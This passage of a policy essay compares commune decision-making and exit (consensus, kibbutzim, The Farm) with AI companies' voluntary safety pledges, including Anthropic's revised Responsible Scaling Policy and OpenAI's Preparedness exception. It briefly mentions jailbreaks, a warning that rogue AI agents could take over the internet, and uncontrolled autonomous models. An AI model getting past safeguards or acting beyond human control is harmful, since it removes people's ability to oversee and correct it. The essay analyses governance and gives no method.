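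The costly acts that AI companies have announced are harder to interpret. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes nine hours on 12 September 2026 in which the heads of rival companies agreed that they should slow down. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a slower pace. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each endorsed it in public posts, and gave up very little by doing so. But Altman also said, in an interview released that day, that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

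By making this decision, OpenAI gave up the money it could have raised from the sale that year, and its investors and staff would have to wait for an easy way to sell their shares. Altman's reason is also plausible, since a company with public shareholders may find it harder to hold back a profitable model. But he only postponed the sale, and less than four months of the year remained. A private company can still raise money from private investors. It also avoids the detailed disclosures about finances and risks required of public companies, and a company with something to hide would value that more than an honest one would. A sincere company would be about as likely as an insincere one to make this decision, so outsiders can't learn much from it about OpenAI's sincerity.

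Berkowitz suggests that self-interest could explain the whole day. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators had found that cracking down on AI was popular, and publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. He adds that the companies may only be choosing between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches". How large a sacrifice is relative to what the company stands to gain matters more than its absolute size.

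That point also applies to Anthropic, which says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is a more definite sacrifice than a postponed share sale, although the figure is Anthropic's own. But some of those customers could have used its models to build competing ones, and refusing to serve them was likely to please the US government. Amodei argues in his essay that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If he is right, protecting that lead makes a slowdown possible, but it also protects Anthropic's sales, so a company with no interest in safety might have made the same choice.

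David Sacks proposed a more demanding test, although he meant it as a taunt, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that would favour the companies they were supposed to restrain. An insincere company would be very unlikely to accept the disadvantage of slowing down alone, so passing Sacks's test would be strong evidence of sincerity. Failing it would be much weaker evidence of insincerity, because a sincere company might believe that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to someone more reckless.

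Henrich's theory gives companies a different reason to make sacrifices. Amodei warned in his essay that rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. If a company says this while releasing new models at its usual speed, its staff, its rivals and the public have a reason to treat the danger as imaginary. A visible sacrifice might persuade them that the company believes its own warning, and some of them might then start to believe it too. This could work even on people who don't care whether Anthropic is a good company, but only if the sacrifice would make no commercial sense unless the danger were real.

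AI companies are much more like secular communes than religious ones, since their investors expect financial returns. If the result from Sosis and Bressler carries over, adding burdens to a pledge just to make it look serious will not make it last longer. The result is less discouraging for burdens that are useful in themselves. A three-month test can catch a dangerous model even if running it impresses nobody, whereas giving up coffee could help a socialist colony only as a signal.

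## Consensus and other ways of deciding

A group needs to decide what burdens its members should accept before asking them to accept any. Many communes decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes only if no member blocks it. Rival companies negotiating a joint pledge are in a similar position because none of them can force another to sign.

### What consensus requires

Under consensus, a member can think a proposal is mediocre, say so, and still let it through. Dancing Rabbit, an ecovillage in Missouri, looks for a solution "that everyone can live with", according to its *Governance*. Unanimity, which people often confuse with consensus, requires every member to vote in favour. Under majority voting, a proposal passes if more than half the members support it, however strongly the others object. A group with no procedure can't tell when it has decided anything, as Grundstein's commune found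 when work began on the catamaran.

In a commune of 30 people who all take part, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | A proposal passes if | Fewest members who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All 30 vote for it | 1 |
| Consensus | Nobody blocks it | 1 |
| Three-quarters vote | At least 23 vote for it | 8 |
| Majority vote | At least 16 vote for it | 15 |
| No procedure | Somebody starts doing it | Depends who they are |

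One person can stop a proposal under either unanimity or consensus. Under unanimity they only have to withhold their vote, but under consensus they have to block the proposal openly. Many groups also expect them to argue that the proposal would harm the group, which is harder than saying they dislike it.

### One proposal from draft to decision

Suppose the 30 members sell cheese, and some want a laboratory to test every batch before it goes on sale, which would delay each sale by two weeks. *Types of Meetings/Gatherings*, one community's guide to its own procedure, describes the early steps. A committee looks into the question and drafts a proposal, which must be available a week before the community meeting. The agenda is circulated a day or two ahead, and a facilitator runs the meeting.

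In a typical consensus meeting, the facilitator asks first for questions and then for concerns. The member who keeps the accounts says the commune can't afford two weeks without cheese money in the spring, so the committee moves the starting date to the autumn. The facilitator asks whether anyone still objects. One member thinks the tests are a waste of money but doesn't want to prevent them, so he stands aside. The proposal can pass without his support, but the minutes record his doubts and he has to follow the rule like everyone else. Another member believes the delay would ruin the dairy. If she blocks the proposal, it fails and the commune keeps selling untested cheese.

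A block therefore leaves the group's existing practice in place. The committee usually tries again with a new draft, but some groups also have a fallback vote, so that a block prolongs discussion instead of acting as a permanent veto. In *Re: Question about Consent Governance*, RPD describes one at Cornerstone, a cohousing community where 75 per cent of the participating households can overrule an objection once nearly everyone feels there has been enough discussion. The community had used it three times since 2013. RPD was the only objector in two of those votes, lost both, and reports that the neighbours "all remain friends (mostly)".

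Consensus gets harder as a group grows. The Cohousing Association of the United States calls it the traditional standard for cohousing but recommends handing many decisions to smaller groups, since 50 people can't be expected to agree on which roofer to hire. Dancing Rabbit used to make decisions in meetings of the whole community. Global Ecovillage Network's *Why Dancing Rabbit Changed its Governance* explains that attendance fell as the village grew and people knew each other less well. Some of the members who had done most of the governing burned out, and the few who still came to meetings had more say than anyone else. The members now elect a council of seven, who serve staggered two-year terms and decide by consensus.

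### Freeman and Levine on groups without structure

Jo Freeman had described a more serious version of Dancing Rabbit's problem decades earlier. She was active in the American women's liberation movement, many of whose groups were proud of having no leaders and no structure. Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, argued that such groups get rulers anyway:

1. Any group that meets for long enough develops some structure, because its members differ in talent, temperament and background.
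2. If it has no formal structure, an informal one makes all the decisions. This is usually a circle of friends who talk between meetings, and who listen to each other more and interrupt each other less than they do other people.
3. The group never gave these friends their power, so it can't take it away or make them answer for how they use it.
4. While everyone believes that the group has no structure, nobody can propose limits on the people who run it.

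Freeman concluded that a group can't choose whether to have a structure, only whether to have a formal one. She didn't think the friends who had influence were conspirators. They would have been friends even without the movement, and some of them used their influence responsibly, but only because they chose to. She also thought that unstructured groups were good at getting people to talk about their lives and bad at getting anything done.

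Freeman's remedy was to give named people specific tasks by a democratic procedure and make them answerable to those who chose them. She also wanted the group to spread authority widely, rotate jobs, assign them by ability rather than popularity, and give everyone access to its information and resources. She accepted that friends would still have influence, but these rules would make it possible to challenge that influence.

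The third premise is the easiest to doubt, at least for communes. People who live together can punish a bossy housemate without any formal office, for example by refusing to go along with the next idea. But members outside the circle of friends are the least able to do this, and in Grundstein's commune influence came from having cash, which the other members could hardly take away by a vote.

Another feminist, Cathy Levine, replied sharply to Freeman's essay in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), and *Untying the Knot* (Freeman and Levine, 1984) reprinted the two together. Levine objected that Freeman had considered only one way to build a movement, a large organisation with central control, and had ignored small groups in voluntary association. She argued that women had turned to small groups because bureaucracy deprived them of control over their lives, and she saw no sense in recreating it.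 She also denied that formal structure gets rid of elites, because meetings reward aggressive and articulate people, who were almost always men. She wanted the revolution to follow "the model of friendships", with small groups whose members trust each other and can notice when one person dominates and another stays silent, and learn to deal with it.

Levine is right that a formal meeting can produce its own elite. Dancing Rabbit had a procedure, and power still went to whoever had the stamina to keep attending. But Freeman's informal rulers came to power through friendship, and Levine doesn't explain what a member with no friends in the group should do. They also disagree less than their titles suggest. Freeman thought loose groups worked well for discussion, and Levine was defending only small ones. For a dozen people who know each other well, Levine may be right. With 90 people, or with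 companies whose representatives meet a few times a year, Freeman's argument is much stronger.

### Planners and managers at Twin Oaks

Twin Oaks doesn't use consensus for its ordinary decisions. *Integrating the Individual and Community* (Bernhards, 2013), a master's thesis based on a stay of about three weeks, describes how the community is run. Three planners, who serve staggered 18-month terms, make the long-range decisions and prepare the annual budget. Each area of work, such as the dairy or the garden, has a manager or a small team. The managers of related areas form councils, and there were 18 councils at the time.

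A member who disagrees with the dairy manager first talks to the manager, and can then appeal to the agriculture council, the planners, and finally the whole community, where more than half the members can override the decision. The community had 90 adults in 2012, so an override needed 46 of them. Under consensus, one determined person could have stopped the decision. At East Wind Community, two-thirds of full members can overrule any decision or change the bylaws, according to *Self-Governance at East Wind* (2015).

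This is close to what Freeman recommended. Everyone knows who runs the dairy and where to complain about them, and planners serve limited terms. Members who manage one area work under someone else in another, and Bernhards thinks this does the most to prevent an informal hierarchy.

Overrides are uncommon, and Bernhards took this to mean that members rarely felt they needed one. But a member told her that people look down on an override they see as a refusal to compromise, so members might put up with decisions they dislike to avoid disapproval. Bernhards didn't attend any meetings of the planners or councils, where an elite of the kind Bowdler describes would have been easiest to see.

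Nobody seems to have compared how long communes last under different ways of deciding. Acorn, which Twin Oaks members helped found nearby in 1993, decides by consensus and had 24 members when Bernhards wrote. Acorn has lasted more than thirty years and Twin Oaks nearly sixty, so a commune can apparently survive for decades with or without consensus.

### What living communities report

The survey by Rubin and colleagues is the best evidence on whether the choice of decision method matters to members. Of the communities that described how they made major decisions, 72 per cent used consensus or a modified form of it, 14 per cent voted, 9 per cent had a council and 5 per cent followed a single leader. On a separate question about leadership, about a third of communities answered that they had no leader and that members were "functionally equal in decision-making". The other options were a single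 leader, a small group of leaders, and no formal leader but some informal ones.

| | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Uses consensus | 6.76 |
| Uses another method | 6.53 |
| No leader and equal members | 7.16 |
| Any other leadership structure | 6.41 |

The difference for consensus was small enough to be chance, but the difference for equality was statistically significant. It grew to 0.88 points, about half a standard deviation, after the researchers adjusted for the community's age, racial make-up, shared political or religious background, and requirements for joining. Adding the two measures of decision-making raised the share of variation the model explained from 4.5 to 11.1 per cent. Rubin and colleagues conclude that, of the factors they tested, decision-making structure matters most to whether communities report progress towards their aims.

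That conclusion goes further than the data, since the satisfaction scale covers only decision-making. Two of its statements are that the process "involves everyone" and "excludes some voices". A spokesperson who has just described the members as equal is likely to agree with the first and disagree with the second, so part of the result is nearly true by definition. The comparison of leadership structures is based on only about 150 communities. A survey taken at one time also can't show whether equality makes members content or contented members feel equal.

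The finding that leaderless communities came out best doesn't refute Freeman either. She argued that the people with the most informal power are usually the keenest to say that a group has no structure, and a community's spokesperson may well be one of them. The more useful result for a safety pledge is that communities that used consensus were not clearly happier with their decisions than those that didn't.

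### What AI companies have in place of a meeting

Within a company, the chief executive normally makes the final decision, but some companies have tried to limit that power. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes the arrangement at OpenAI in October 2024. A team that tested models for dangerous abilities reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which could refer a case to the company's leaders and the board. The leaders decided what to do, and the board could overrule them. But the chief executive appointed the members of the advisory group, and the board depended on that group and the testing team for its information.

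In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but within days he was back and that board was being replaced. Although the organisation chart gave the board control, the company's staff and investors turned out to have more power, a problem Freeman would have recognised. Caputo proposes that the board should approve appointments to the safety groups, that members should be protected from dismissal, and that the groups should have a budget that doesn't depend on the company's growth.

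The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing to a commune meeting among AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in 2023. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one each from those four firms, Amazon and Meta. To join, a firm must be able to build or widely deploy frontier models, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute. The Forum had $3 million in operating revenue in its 2025 financial year.

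The Frontier Model Forum's job is to identify good practices, support research and help members share information. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous new abilities. A research fund that the Forum now manages gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. The annual report mentions no power to inspect or punish members. The Forum's *Our mission* says that member fees fund the organisation and that a board of members' representatives oversees it, but not how the board votes. The voting rule may not matter much, because even if four members could outvote two, the two would have no obligation to adopt the practice the others chose.

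The Forum's newest product is a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the scale combines scores for how much a jailbreak would help an attacker and how easy it is to find and use. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and will test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Companies need a common scale to compare their failures, but this one doesn't oblige them to fix any jailbreak, even one they give the worst possible rating.

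### Why rivals tend to agree on weak rules

Suppose five companies are negotiating a minimum period of safety testing before each release. Each has a longest period it would accept, and would rather have no rule than a longer period.

| Company | Longest test it would accept |
|---|---|
| A | 12 weeks |
| B | 10 weeks |
| C | 8 weeks |
| D | 6 weeks |
| E | 2 weeks |

Under majority vote, the companies could adopt an eight-week test with the support of A, B and C. Under consensus, E would block anything over two weeks, so two weeks is the longest test they could adopt. Admitting a sixth company could shorten that limit but not lengthen it. This is awkward for the Forum, which deliberately defines a frontier model broadly enough to admit firms somewhat behind the leaders.

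A commune faces the same arithmetic, but its members have more reason to give way. The woman who blocks the cheese tests shares the dairy's income with everyone else, so she also loses if a customer falls ill. Company E might gain from having no rule, particularly if its rivals test for eight weeks anyway and it releases its models first. The woman also has to block the tests in front of the people she lives with. If companies negotiate in private, outsiders see only the final text and can't hold E responsible for weakening it.

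A weak rule that everyone follows can still be better than a strong one that some ignore. If A, B and C adopted an eight-week test and E left the agreement, E might not test at all, when under consensus it would have tested for two weeks. That loss matters a lot if E is the company most likely to release something dangerous. If the most dangerous models come from A, B and C, the longer test is better, provided they keep to it while E takes their customers.

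Consensus is also supposed to produce rules that members accept as their own. Dancing Rabbit says that a 51 per cent vote can leave many people unhappy, while consensus makes members more likely to keep supporting a decision. This is plausible, given the village's years of experience with the method, but the survey found no clear gain in satisfaction from consensus. Being satisfied with a rule is also different from obeying it when that requires a sacrifice.

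### The wording of real pledges

The Dumfries House Principles are one test of these claims. LaCasse reports that the negotiations took two months, that the Ditchley Foundation drafted the text, and that the developers committed themselves to "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI. It's hard to name a product that a signatory would have to withdraw because of that phrase. We would expect such vague wording if every large company had an effective veto. But the principles were never meant to be detailed regulations, so they might have been just as vague if a single company had written them.

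The Seoul commitments are a better test of whether agreement always produces weak promises, because they include a demanding promise to hold back models that are too risky. The companies were able to agree on it by letting each signatory decide what counts as too risky. A single level of risk for all 16 would probably have had to be one that the least cautious company could accept. The Forum's guidance on biological risks, which is not a pledge, has similar gaps. The Forum's annual report describes "emerging industry consensus" on the point at which a model's abilities "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". A company that passed this point could do nothing and say it had decided that nothing was required.

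The Seoul wording gives companies as much ownership of the rules as possible, since each company writes its own. If companies are more likely to follow rules they wrote themselves, they should keep these promises better than the White House commitments, which were the same for everyone. Nobody appears to have scored the two pledges in a way that would show this. Amazon, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed their part in the jailbreak scale, so companies seem to take some pride in rules they helped to write, but the scale has not yet made any of them give up a release.

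Some of the companies may be moving away from consensus. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that they had first wanted federal oversight, and that the body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

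The companies' model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. Its staff make and enforce rules without every broker's agreement, which is more like the planners at Twin Oaks than a consensus meeting. FINRA can also fine or expel brokers, and American law requires most brokerage firms to belong to it. But the AI companies haven't said what powers their own body would have. If it can't bind a company that votes against a standard, Company E will still have its veto.

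## Leaving the group

Company E's veto works because it can always leave the talks, and a commune member who loses an argument can also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how the option to leave affects an organisation. People who think it is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Their choice depends partly on what they would lose by leaving. If they would lose little, few will spend a year in meetings to change the kitchen rota.

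### Who goes when leaving is easy

Easy exit can help a commune by letting dissenters leave peacefully. People who hated the labour quota at Twin Oaks could leave instead of spending years fighting it, and nobody had to expel them. On the ten-person farm described earlier, each of the nine workers gains $50 a day while supporting one idler, and $60 if the idler leaves.

When leaving is easy, a group can also lose the people it most needs. Hirschman argued that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although their complaints would have been the most useful. One of his examples was parents who move their children from a declining state school to a private one. The parents who remain are less likely to protest. Rain Jacopetti, who had cooked most of the meals at Morning Star, left while the strangers in her rooms stayed.

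### Israeli kibbutzim and the cost of leaving

The best data on who leaves come from the kibbutzim, Israeli communes that traditionally shared income equally among members. There are more than 250, and the oldest dates from 1910. Abramitzky's *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off* lists three reasons an economist would expect equal sharing to collapse. The most able members have a reason to leave because they can earn more elsewhere, people who expect to earn little have a reason to join, and everybody has a reason to slack.

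In *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (2004), he tested the first two predictions by following individuals from Israel's 1983 census to its 1995 census, and both held. According to *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, a later paper from the same project, people who left were more educated than those who stayed. Less educated leavers went on to earn wages that suggest they had abilities the census hadn't recorded. People who joined a kibbutz had earned less beforehand than people who didn't, and this gap was widest among the more educated.

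These results cover only twelve years, and an economist reviewing Abramitzky's later book, *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, advised care in applying them to a longer period. The twelve years also include a financial crisis, when able members had unusually strong reasons to leave.

Kibbutzim nevertheless kept most of their able members for decades, and Abramitzky thinks shared wealth partly explains why. Members owned almost nothing privately, so they couldn't sell their share when they left. "You can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house," he told Stanford Magazine in *Farm Report*. The kibbutzim also put applicants through long trial periods, which helped keep out people who would take more than they gave.

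The crisis made it possible to test this explanation. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily while inflation was high, and when the Israeli government brought inflation down in 1985, their debts became very expensive to repay. Some were hit much harder than others, so Abramitzky (2008) could compare them in *The Limits of Equality*. He found that richer kibbutzim lost fewer members and stayed more equal. He measured wealth partly by a credit rating from 1 to 4. Each extra rating point was associated with an exit rate about 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points lower, depending on which kibbutzim and which other factors he included. The exit rates of the worst-rated and best-rated kibbutzim would therefore differ by about one to three percentage points.

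A good credit rating might also be a sign of competent managers or committed members, either of which would have kept people from leaving anyway. Abramitzky tried to account for commitment by using the decline in each kibbutz's vote for socialist parties. That is a reasonable measure of political belief, but not of how well a kibbutz was managed.

Shared wealth can keep people in a group, as a hypothetical kibbutz of ten members shows. Five members produce $140 a day each, five produce $60, and they split the $1,000 equally, so each gets $100. Each member also gets $50 a day in value from the houses, dining hall and swimming pool, but only while they stay. A strong producer therefore gets $150 a day inside and could earn $140 outside. If a debt crisis then reduces the value of the shared property to $30 a day each, a strong producer gets only $130 inside and would earn more by leaving.

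| Arrangement | Strong producer gets | Weak producer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis, equal shares | $150 | $150 |
| After the crisis, equal shares | $140, by leaving | $90 |
| After the crisis, no sharing of income | $170 | $90 |
| After the crisis, shares of $112 and $88 | $142 | $118 |

If the kibbutz insists on equal shares after the crisis, the strong producers leave and the weak ones end up with $90, the same as they would have had without income sharing. Paying the strong producers slightly more keeps them in the kibbutz, and the weak producers get $118.

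Many real kibbutzim moved in this direction. From the 1990s onwards they began to pay members partly according to the work they did, while keeping some common services and a safety net. By about 2010, roughly three-quarters had given up full equality. (The federations that linked kibbutzim together also helped some of them through their debts.)

### The Farm after 1983

The Farm in Tennessee made a similar change much more abruptly. Its founder, Stephen Gaskin, had taught a popular open class in San Francisco, and several hundred of his followers travelled with him in a convoy of buses before buying land near Summertown in 1971. New members gave their possessions to the community, which met their needs from a common fund. The Farm also took in many visitors and offered to deliver the babies of women who had nowhere else to go.

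By the early 1980s the commune had about 1,500 residents and debts that seem to have been around $1 million, though accounts differ. Interest rates were high, a recession had reduced the building work that members did for outsiders, and farming had lost money. A debt of $1 million comes to less than $700 per resident, but a large share of the residents were children, and members who left took none of the debt with them.

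The Farm ended its common fund in 1983, a change members called the Changeover. Each adult now had to earn a living and pay dues towards the debt and shared costs such as roads and water. The land stayed in common ownership. Many families left because they couldn't find paid work in rural Tennessee, and others left because they had joined for the sharing. Within a few years the population had fallen to a few hundred, and it has been around 200 in recent decades.

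Fear of losing people was a reason for the kibbutzim to relax the rule, but relaxing it at The Farm also drove people out. Both outcomes fit Hirschman's account because members value different things, so a rule that keeps one person in the group can make another want to leave.

The Farm failed in 1983 if its purpose was to share income, but it still succeeds as a way for a group of friends to live together on common land, with their own school and midwives. The residents could reasonably settle for that, but the hundreds who left had come to live in a commune that shared its income, and they had lost it.

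The kibbutzim suggest judging a group that replaces its central rule by whether the new rule serves the original purpose better than trying to keep the old one would have. This is fairer than asking whether the old rule survived. Partial sharing in the invented kibbutz passes this test because the weak producers do better than they would if the kibbutz insisted on equality. But any group that drops a demanding rule can claim that the rule would have failed anyway. The poorer kibbutzim had evidence for this claim because their members were already leaving. A company that makes the same claim about a safety pledge should also have evidence.

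### Three ways for a company to leave a pledge

An AI company can refuse to sign a pledge, as Amazon and Microsoft did with the Accord. It can sign and later withdraw, though no company seems to have openly withdrawn from any of the four joint pledges. Or it can remain a signatory and rewrite its own rule, as the Seoul commitments allow.

People quickly notice when a company refuses to sign a public statement. In July 2026, Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios reported the news under the headline *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). That letter wasn't a safety pledge, but a name missing from a safety pledge would be just as easy to spot, and an open withdrawal would be even more conspicuous. A change is harder to notice when a company rewrites its own rule, because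 the list of signatories stays the same and outsiders have to compare two long documents to find out what is different.

Several companies have reversed their own rules in this way. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed these bans and began seeking defence partnerships.

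### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised stricter safeguards if a model became capable of, for example, helping to make biological weapons. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The promise didn't depend on what other companies did.

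On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which separates the steps Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic hopes to promote the second, more demanding set, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the post that announced the change. First, it couldn't tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND had described the highest level of security for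 model weights as "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it said it chose not to because that would undermine the spirit of the policy. This counts in its favour, because a company that openly drops a promise is easier to criticise than one that keeps the promise in name but quietly makes it meaningless.

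These reasons rested on Anthropic's argument that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

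The argument is sound if rivals would ignore a pause and if a careful company at the front makes the others more careful. But every frontier AI company could make the same argument, just as every member of the ten-person farm could point out that the others might stay in bed. A kibbutz that relaxed its rules in the 1990s could point to members who had already left, whereas Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up its promise before the promise had required a long pause, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it.

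### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The policy still contains promises to delay, but most of them now depend on what competitors do. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, describes three situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
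| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it is safe | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is fairly firm in the first two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, for instance, it says it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed". The table has no row for a careless competitor close behind, the situation Anthropic considered likely when it rewrote the policy. In that situation, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

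This resembles a commune member who agrees to wash up as long as everyone else does. Ostrom found that such promises can work in villages where people could see one another complying, but they are fragile when one defector can release everybody. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors with highly capable models, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being able to show that its models are safe. The chance that all four can is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 per cent. With eight competitors it falls to 43 per cent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

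Anthropic can change these promises too. It published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. Some changes have made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports.

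In an earlier change, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic loosened a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated the standard the same month. It explained that the dangers in question didn't depend much on insiders stealing a model, which may well be right. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a rule that changes just as it starts to apply.

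### Whether it was a promise at all

People close to Anthropic disagree about how firm the original commitment was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. It concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on LessWrong replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in that way.

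Both can be right, because the written policy could be revised and staff still described it as binding. Norms depend on what people expect, so what employees told outsiders matters as much as a revision clause most of them never read. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

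If that conclusion spreads, it will damage other developers' credibility as well as Anthropic's. When a company known for its caution drops a promise, everyone has a reason to trust its rivals' promises less. By contrast, a member who leaves Twin Oaks doesn't make the remaining members' labour sheets less believable.

The practice continued after the rule was gone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay applied to training, and that more than 100 additional employees were moving from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a delay to release, and quotes Amodei as saying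 that Anthropic had also held back some models until it could improve the filters that block misuse.

This was a real pause, and under the old policy people might have cited it as proof that the commitment worked. But Anthropic now chooses when to pause, so no one could have accused it of breaking a rule if it had trained the model on schedule.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI has a looser promise of the same kind. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability before releasing it. At the most dangerous level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI added an exception in April 2025. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", it wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

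OpenAI set four conditions for using the exception. It would first confirm that the level of risk in the world had changed. It would also say publicly that it was making an adjustment, determine that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions, because it would keep OpenAI from changing its rules quietly. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one like it may add only a little to the danger. So if OpenAI met the first condition, it could often meet this one too. A third company could then apply the same reasoning to OpenAI's release. If every company promises only to stay somewhat safer than the least safe one, that company determines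 how safe the others have to be.

OpenAI would answer that keeping strict safeguards achieves little when a criminal can use a rival's model instead. This is a fair argument about misuse, since attackers choose the easiest tool. It is much less convincing when the danger is a model acting on its own, because a second uncontrolled model adds to the risk from the first.

### What the change cost Anthropic

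Public criticism is the main penalty for a company that weakens its own pledge, and Anthropic received a great deal of it in November 2026. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cited the decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause.

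The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. By 24 November there were more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Investors seemed untroubled. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised by going public. The shares closed the first day 17 per cent above the offer price, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). When Anthropic announced its delay eleven days later, the shares rose about 7 per cent.

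The share price is a poor measure of what the February decision cost. Investors had known about the change for nine months, so the offer price already reflected it. Some may have liked it, since a company that has promised to stop work under certain conditions is a riskier investment. Other news was also affecting the market. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions worries about data-centre debt and a scandal at Nvidia, and notes that Anthropic had once hoped for a higher valuation. However, the 7 per cent rise suggests that a six-week delay worried investors very little, so the delay is weak evidence of a willingness to sacrifice profit.

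The damage may be greater among people who would decide whether to work at Anthropic partly on the basis of its safety work. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public. Amodei believes such pressure is strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that rival companies adopt a responsible practice once a few recruits have told them they chose Anthropic because of it. By the same logic, Anthropic should lose recruits when it drops a practice, though nobody seems to have measured whether it has.

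The statement is also an imperfect test of how much withdrawal harms a developer, because the signatories had different grievances. They included people who want AI development to stop and people who want it to go as fast as possible, and the second group would hardly have objected to Anthropic abandoning a promise to pause. Many may have signed over Anthropic's research on self-improving AI or its lobbying, and would have done so even if the old policy had still been in force.

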